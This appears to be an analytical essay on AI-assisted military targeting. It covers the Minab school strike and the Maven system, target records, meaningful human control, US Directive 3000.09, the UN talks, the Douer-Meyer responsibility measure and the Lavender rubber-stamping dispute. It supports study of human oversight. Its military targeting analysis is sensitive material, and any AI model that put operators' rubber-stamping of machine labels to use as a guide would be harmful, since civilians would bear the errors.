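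High confidence in the recognition of the building would not have helped either. If an analyst or a program had correctly identified it as part of a military compound when the record was new, a score of 0.99 would have been justified then, but it would not have shown what the building was used for years later.

The number of old records also matters. Suppose 2% of the buildings on a list of 1,000 targets change their use each year. Without checks, about 20 entries would be wrong after one year and about 183 after ten, since 0.98¹⁰ is about 0.817. The 2% is invented, and most changes would not turn a barracks into a school, but staff who approve a long list of old targets should expect some errors.

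### What Maven's role may have been

The Maven Smart System's role is still disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials described using Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve the Maven tools that use Claude, Anthropic's language model. Semafor's sources blame people rather than AI.

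These accounts do not contradict each other. Maven could have recommended the site without using Claude, because the underlying database listed it as military, and officers could then have approved the recommendation. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), a Pentagon investigation found that old intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed to the error. The Pentagon has not published its findings, so outsiders cannot tell how much Maven contributed or whether any image-recognition software examined the site.

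More is known about what changed afterwards. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026, describes dozens of changes to Maven by Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, the company that makes the system. The software can now:

- reassess the intelligence behind a target
- flag anomalies and inconsistencies
- help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use.

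The military also added more public information about civilian activity and tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets before a strike. Officials stressed that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself. It also cannot correct old entries in the military's official databases.

That last limit could undo much of the benefit, because if Maven flags a building as a probable school but the official record still lists a military site, another system may import the old entry the next day. Someone has to correct the record at its source and tell every unit that copied it. The new checks also need the kind of testing that earlier sections described for recognition software. The reports do not give the share of wrongly listed buildings that Maven now catches, or the number of false warnings it raises. Officers who were willing to bypass old warnings may bypass new ones too if most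 turn out to be wrong.

An older case is closer to ATR. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's image-recognition software detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends. A ground commander then called in an attack, according to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, a summary of reporting by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars. The attack killed the two friends, and the labourer lost an arm. The US military rejected the labourer's claim and never released the results of a second review.

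The software seems to have correctly detected a vehicle, but the label "vehicle" gives no information about who is inside, and a commander can easily read more into a mark that appears in the middle of a raid. The published summary does not establish what the commander saw on the screen, or whether the detection led to the decision or merely came before it. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The correlation in the title is weak evidence that Maven caused deaths, since Airwars' figures for Somalia, for instance, also reflect changes in US policy.

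### Keeping the history with the target

In all of these cases, an object needs a record that stays attached to it from the first image to the final decision. The record for the tank at the edge of the wood might look like this.

| Field | Example | Error it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | Infrared frame 88214 | Counting one image as several sources |
| Time of that evidence | 14:32:07 | Treating an old sighting as current |
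| Confidence and alternatives | Tank 0.80, personnel carrier 0.13; allegiance not established | Reporting a type or allegiance that nobody has confirmed |
| Processing | Software label; operator agreed after viewing the same frame | Mistaking AI output for a full human assessment |
| Last recheck | Name, time and new evidence examined | Approval based only on an earlier approval |
| Expiry | 14:45 unless somebody sees the tank again | A symbol that stays on the map indefinitely |

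The time in the second row has to be when the sensor made the observation. Many systems also record when somebody last edited an entry, and showing that time instead could make a ten-year-old record look new after a clerk corrects a spelling mistake.

Commanders don't need every field at once. A briefing line could read "Very likely a tank, type and side unconfirmed, one infrared image from 14:32, nobody has rechecked". The staff can show the other fields if the commander asks. When a unit must keep a source secret, it can still attach a code number that has no other meaning, so that other units can see when two reports share a source without learning what it is.

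Each target needs a named person responsible for rechecking it, because keeping a record doesn't ensure that anyone will. That person has to open the original evidence and look for anything newer, such as a recent satellite image or a public map. They also need the authority to take the target off the list. Someone who only signs the form adds no evidence, and a rechecker who sees the earlier verdict first may agree with it because of automation bias.

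Human Rights Watch (2026) lists safeguards that US forces had adopted in recent years, including using several intelligence sources for a target, consulting teams that advise on civilians in the area, and confirming that the target is a lawful military objective before approving a strike. The record in the table would make it possible to check whether staff had applied these safeguards to a particular target.

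Minab suggests that expiry should block a strike, not just trigger a message. When a target expires, the software could remove it from the strike list until the named person renews it. A commander might still need to override the block in an emergency, and the log should then record the commander's name and reason. The right expiry time depends on the object. A tank's position may be useless after a few minutes, while a bunker might reasonably stay on the list for months.

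The obvious objection to rechecking targets is that it takes too long. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites reports of more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. If each recheck took 30 minutes, the first day's targets would need 500 hours of work, or about 42 analysts on 12-hour shifts. Over the whole campaign, the average was about 340 targets a day, which 15 analysts could handle.

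Rechecking could take more work than estimated, since some targets need a new satellite image or an expert who knows the area. But staff prepare many fixed targets long before a war and can recheck them in advance, as long as they check again for recent changes just before the strike. Moving targets leave less time, so a commander may have to choose between acting on one uncertain image and losing the target. In that case, the display should at least make clear that there is only one image.

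## Judging whether the operator is in control

When an operator acts on one uncertain image, the armed force can still say that a person made the decision. Many governments and campaign groups demand meaningful human control, which requires that people are not only present but have the understanding, time and power to decide on the use of force. At UN talks in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of this kind, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

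Official wordings differ. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the United Kingdom for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that neither the American phrase nor "meaningful human control" has an agreed definition. US diplomats explained in 2016 that their phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the situation. This is reasonable, since a ship's crew under missile attack cannot study each missile as closely as they should study a building before a planned strike. But the phrase must be turned into specific questions before anyone can use it to inspect a display.

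### Five questions about a display

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Does the operator understand the output? | Operators' own explanations of what "tank, 0.80" means | They think the score covers allegiance |
| Does the operator have other evidence? | A list of what the operator can see or ask for besides the label | The operator sees only a symbol |
| Is there enough time? | The time available, and the time a proper check takes | The check takes longer than the time available |
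| Can the operator refuse? | The rules, the controls, and what happened to people who refused | Refusing needs a written reason and approving does not |
| Does the operator sometimes refuse rightly? | Refusals of wrong labels and of right ones | No refusals, or refusals unrelated to errors |

A display has to pass on all five questions. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had about a minute and almost nothing to check the symbol against. The same software may leave an image analyst in control but reduce a gunner to pressing a button, so an assessor needs to answer the questions separately for each kind of user and situation.

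The fourth question covers more than whether there is a "reject" button. Engineers distinguish a person in the loop, who has to approve each engagement, from a person on the loop, who can stop an engagement that will otherwise go ahead. If a radio call distracts the operator during one alert in ten, a weapon that needs approval holds fire on those alerts, while one that fires unless stopped does so without review. Superiors can also discourage refusal, for example by questioning every rejected target and no approved ones.

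The fifth question is the only one about results. An operator can understand the scores, have a second sensor and plenty of time, and still accept everything the system reports. If the unit never finds out what the objects were, assessors will have to use tests with known answers.

### What the US directive requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A later version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that marks possible targets for a gunner is semi-autonomous if the gunner still decides which ones to engage.

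For both kinds, the display and controls must:

- be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take
- give "transparent feedback on system status"
- provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off.

The directive also requires technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain, and training that covers the system's limitations. It does not require the interface to show confidence, alternative identifications, the age of the data or disagreement between sensors. A screen with a green "system ready" light, the label "T-72" and a working off switch could arguably meet the three interface requirements while hiding a 45% chance that the label is wrong. The requirement for human judgment might still rule out such a screen, but a reviewer making that argument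 would have no specific rule to cite.

A second weakness is the directive's scope, which excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. Recognition software on an unarmed surveillance drone may fall outside it, even if a commander orders a strike based on the map symbol the software produces. Just Security raises a similar concern about AI that plans or advises before anyone aims a weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons also do not need the senior-official review required for most new autonomous weapons, although they still require testing, training and legal review.

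The definition of selecting a target also leaves a gap because it lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent against a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier and that has since scattered. A tank moving at 10 metres a second could travel 12 kilometres in that time. If the drones search that far and attack whatever they recognise as those tanks, it is doubtful that the operator selected the targets in any useful sense.

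The directive's status became uncertain in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in January "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. But in July, Just Security and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) both treated the requirement as still in force. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

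The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". A person with an off switch could satisfy that definition without knowing whether any particular label was right. Senator Ruben Gallego was concerned about the short deadline, and in a letter to the Pentagon he asked how the new version would prevent autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from attacking American troops (Gallego, 2026).

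A Senate committee proposed more specific rules the same month, in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or stop the system
- a fail-safe that lets people take manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
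- a central record of failures and near misses.

The last two would help most with the fifth question, because assessors could compare what the operator saw with what happened. Even this list leaves out calibration and alternatives, although "adequate" monitoring data could reasonably include both.

Written requirements also need enforcing. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed military AI projects, including target recognition, and found that the projects did not always follow the Pentagon's guidelines closely.

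### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks concern weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated them, according to the common description given by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. A recognition aid that advises a gunner is therefore not the main subject of the talks. It becomes relevant if the gunner approves every suggestion automatically, because the result is much the same as if the weapon had fired by itself.

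A UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons finished three years of work on 5 September 2026. Drafts discussed during the talks called for training, understandable controls and measures to reduce automation bias among operators. That wording identifies the right problem but sets no test for compliance, so a government could claim to comply after a single training lecture. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed to the final text, which was not public at the time. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the group's final report "significantly watered down" but reports record support for negotiating binding rules.

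"U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reported that governments agreed on 21 November to start developing international rules. According to the article, experts have two years to draft them, and governments have not decided whether they will be legally binding. The article adds that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement and that Russia has also resisted binding rules.

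### Doubt about whether a target is civilian

Existing law already limits what an operator may do with an uncertain label. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains three relevant rules for the states that have joined it:

- If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat them as one (Article 50).
- If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not (Article 52).
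- Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that it is not (Article 57).

None of these rules gives a percentage, and states disagree about how much doubt is enough to trigger them. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it declared that the rule on people applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The United States has not joined the treaty, but under the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law of war manual, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, a UN tribunal asked whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, with the information they had, that the target was a combatant.

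A test of reasonableness allows for circumstances that a single probability threshold would leave out. Watching a vehicle for ten more minutes may be feasible on an empty road, but not when it is about to fire on a patrol. A commander who was 95% certain may still have acted unlawfully if he could easily have checked a second sensor, while less certainty may have been enough if the threat was immediate and he had no way to check. Commanders also often rely on information that can't be expressed as a probability, such as a villager's warning or a driver's behavior.

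A fixed percentage would also be easy to misuse with recognition software. Suppose a treaty required 95%. An uncalibrated network can output 0.95 for almost anything, and even a calibrated score for "truck" does not show who is using the truck. If commanders treated 95% as permission to fire, a thousand attacks at exactly that percentage would be expected to hit 50 wrong targets. The 98% threshold in the earlier cost example came from invented costs and has no legal standing either.

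The law affects how the display should be designed. An operator has reason to doubt that a vehicle is military if the screen shows "T-72 or bus", but not if it shows only "T-72". If the software calculates a 5% chance that the vehicle is a bus and the designer leaves that off the screen, the operator loses information that should prompt another look. A lawyer reviewing a new display could therefore ask how low the probability of a civilian vehicle must be before the display hides it, and why the designer chose that threshold.

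### Measuring the operator's share of a decision

Most discussions treat control as a matter of judgment. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose to measure one part of it. They are interested in causal responsibility, meaning how much a person actually contributes to the outcomes, which may differ from the duties on paper and from legal blame. For an operator who receives a label Y and makes the final decision Z to engage or hold fire, their measure is

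Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), with the sum running over the possible decisions z

Entropy is 1 bit when two decisions are equally likely and 0 when one of them is certain. H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty about the decision that remains after seeing the label. The measure is therefore the share of the uncertainty about the decision that the label does not remove. It is 0 if the label determines the decision and 1 if the label does not help predict it.

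Suppose half the objects are targets, both kinds of error are equally serious, and the software correctly labels 80% of targets and 80% of other objects. The operator has evidence independent of the software's and a sensitivity (d') of 2, which would make the operator right 84% of the time alone. An operator who combines the two sources perfectly will engage 84 of every 100 objects labelled "target" and 16 of every 100 labelled "not a target".

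- Overall, the operator engages half the objects, so H(Z) = 1 bit.
- For either label, H(Z | Y) = −0.84 log₂ 0.84 − 0.16 log₂ 0.16 = 0.63 bits.
- The operator's responsibility is 0.63 / 1, or 63%.

The next table repeats the calculation for the same operator with worse and better software.

| Software alone | Operator with software | Labels overridden | Wrong labels caught | Operator's responsibility |
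|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right | 85% right | 38% | 79% | 96% |
| 80% right | 89% right | 16% | 62% | 63% |
| 95% right | 96% right | 2.2% | 32% | 15% |
| 99% right | 99% right | 0.15% | 10% | 2% |

The operator's skill and formal authority to decide are the same in every row. As the software improves, the decisions get better and the operator's responsibility almost disappears. Relying on the software this much is right under these assumptions, since an operator who overrode the 99% software more often would make more mistakes. Douer and Meyer prove that, in their model, responsibility decreases with the machine's sensitivity and increases with the person's. In their example, where a fifth of the objects are targets, responsibility is below 20% whenever the machine's d' is more than double the person's.

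They conclude that requiring a person in the loop can be "misleading and futile", because the person may be blamed for outcomes they hardly influenced. They see two clear alternatives, which are to allow full autonomy or to limit the automation. Between the two, if machines keep improving while a person still approves each decision, that person may be there only to satisfy a regulation.

Their later experiments partly support the model. In *Theoretical, Measured, and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2021), people classified items with help from systems of differing quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both the responsibility people took and the responsibility they felt. But people with poor ability and a much better system relied on it less than they should have, and so took more responsibility than was optimal. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's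 Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (2022), one person did the task while another watched. The observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities when they judged the other person's responsibility. An inquiry into a mistaken strike might make the same mistake about an operator who had rightly trusted a good system. These were laboratory tasks with no lives at stake, so they do not show how soldiers would behave.

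### Objections to measuring control this way

A high responsibility score does not prove that the operator has good judgment. An operator who ignored the software and tossed a coin would score 100%, because the software's label would not help predict the operator's decision. Assessors therefore have to report accuracy alongside the responsibility score.

A low score also doesn't prove that the operator is following the label. Suppose the operator never sees the label and is right 90% of the time, and the software is also right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors. They agree on 82% of objects, which gives a score of 68% even though the label had no influence. If both were always right, the score would be zero. The measure captures what the person adds beyond the machine, as Douer and Meyer intend. But to find out whether the label changed the operator's mind, an assessor needs an experiment,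 such as recording an answer before the label appears or varying the label at random, as the West Point study did.

The measure also ignores time. Douer and Meyer acknowledge this and note that people in the loop and on the loop can receive the same score, although the two arrangements would work very differently in the example with the radio call. The model also assumes that the operator knows exactly how good the software is and that conditions do not change. New terrain or a software update would violate these assumptions.

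The formula also gives every decision equal weight. An operator who overrides one label in 700 has a responsibility of about 2%, even if the overridden labels include one on a bus full of passengers. A government may well keep an operator for such cases. The measure covers only the last step. People have already decided where to send the sensor, which objects the software should look for and how high to set the threshold, and a commander can exercise a good deal of control through those choices.

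Another result suggests how a government could give the operator more influence. Operators follow the machine less when their decision threshold, which reflects how they weigh different errors, is far from the machine's. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's responsibility rose from under 10% to between 40% and 50% once the two thresholds differed by more than a factor of ten. An army could create such a difference by telling gunners to hold fire unless they can see a weapon themselves. The gunners would miss more enemies, and the army would have to decide whether the added caution was worth it.

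The table can also help an assessor judge whether an operator is rubber-stamping. Suppose an operator has approved 200 labels in a row. With the 95% software, a person who was using their own evidence well would override about 2.2% of labels and have only a 1% chance of overriding none in 200, so an assessor should suspect that the operator has stopped checking. With the 99% software, the same person would have a 75% chance of overriding none, so 200 straight approvals would be very weak evidence of rubber-stamping.

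### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known accusation of rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in Gaza. Lavender is not ATR because, according to the reporting, it used intelligence data, such as people's communications, to score how likely they were to belong to armed groups, rather than classifying objects in sensor images. A gunner can check an ATR label by looking at the vehicle, but an officer reviewing a name can't see whether that person belongs to an armed group, and checking properly may take much longer.

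The Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and Local Call published the main account in April 2024, based on testimony from six unnamed intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had at one point marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a sample check had found it wrong in about 10% of cases. Early in the war, some of them spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the charge that officers often served as a "rubber stamp".

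The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal conditions for an attack.

Some of these statements can be true together. The rules may have required an independent examination that hurried officers reduced to a glance. A "database" can contain a score that somebody uses to choose targets, so that word does little to resolve the dispute. But the two sides contradict each other on whether software identified suspected militants, and the public evidence consists of anonymous testimony and an official denial. The military has not published logs of review times or refusals, which would be the most useful evidence for an outsider.

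If the officers are right about the 20 seconds, Lavender failed the second and third questions. Reviewing 37,000 names at that speed would take one person about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts. At half an hour per name, it would take about 1,540 shifts. An officer who only confirmed that the target was a man could rightly refuse a woman marked by mistake, but could not catch the main kind of error, which is a civilian man wrongly marked by the software.

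The error rate is less certain than many summaries suggest. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) gives it as 10–20%, higher than the figure in the original reporting. Neither figure measures the share of strikes that were mistaken, because not everyone on the list was attacked and the sample check depended on what the checkers counted as a militant.

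### Whether a person in the loop makes decisions safer

People who distrust the human check argue that it is often only a formality. Keating quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford University researcher and former US Air Force intelligence officer, who says some intelligence officers always failed to mention the uncertainty in their data when giving briefings. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from. People handled both the false report on the Chinese ship and the old record behind the Minab strike, which supports the argument that a person's presence is not enough.

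The opposing argument is that people do catch serious errors. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not pass it on as a real attack. Unlike many operators, he had evidence against the warning and was in a position to report a malfunction. The warning showed only five missiles, far fewer than a real first strike would probably involve, and ground radar had not confirmed them. Officials also discovered the error about the Chinese ship in time to call off the interception. Mackiewicz wants armed forces to require human verification of lethal actions, especially where civilians are likely to die, and wants independent boards to investigate every AI failure.

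A third position is that a well-tested machine may make fewer mistakes than a tired or frightened person. Douer and Meyer predict that future weapons will "almost certainly" outperform people at telling combatants from non-combatants. Human errors are common. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. According to the US military's investigation, the crew had the correct coordinates for a different building, but the aircraft had moved and its sensors pointed to an empty field, so the crew chose the hospital because it seemed to match a verbal description. When the sensors later lined up with the intended building, the crew kept to the description and overrode the sensors, which were now correct. Mackiewicz gives a simpler account, attributing the strike to wrong coordinates from the targeting system.

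The table of responsibilities shows that an operator can improve only slightly on the software. With the 99% software, 10,000 labels include 100 wrong ones. The ideal operator catches about 10 of them and wrongly rejects about 5 correct labels, for a net gain of 5. An operator who rejected 1% of the correct labels would add 99 errors, and the pair would do worse than the software alone. At ten seconds each, the reviews would also take about 28 hours. That time is justified if the 10 caught errors would have led to strikes on civilians and the wrongly rejected labels are enemy tanks that escape for the moment, but it is harder to justify for an analyst counting parked trucks.

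But the third position depends on the 99% figure holding in the field, and the public evidence gives little reason to assume it will. Shaya's network, for example, mislabelled most vehicles in new scenes. Software also repeats its mistakes, so a fault in a recognition program can affect every unit that uses it on the same day, whereas a tired gunner may misjudge one vehicle. Telling a T-72 from a bus is also much easier than telling whether the tank's crew is surrendering, and a high score on the first task is no evidence about the second.

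The case for replacing the operator's judgment is therefore strongest where testers have measured the software in the same conditions, the targets are objects that civilians do not use, and the operator has no time for a useful check. Defending a ship against incoming missiles comes close to this, and the US directive exempts some such defensive weapons from senior review. The case is much weaker when the target is a vehicle on a public road, where an operator with a second sensor and a few minutes can find evidence that the software never had.
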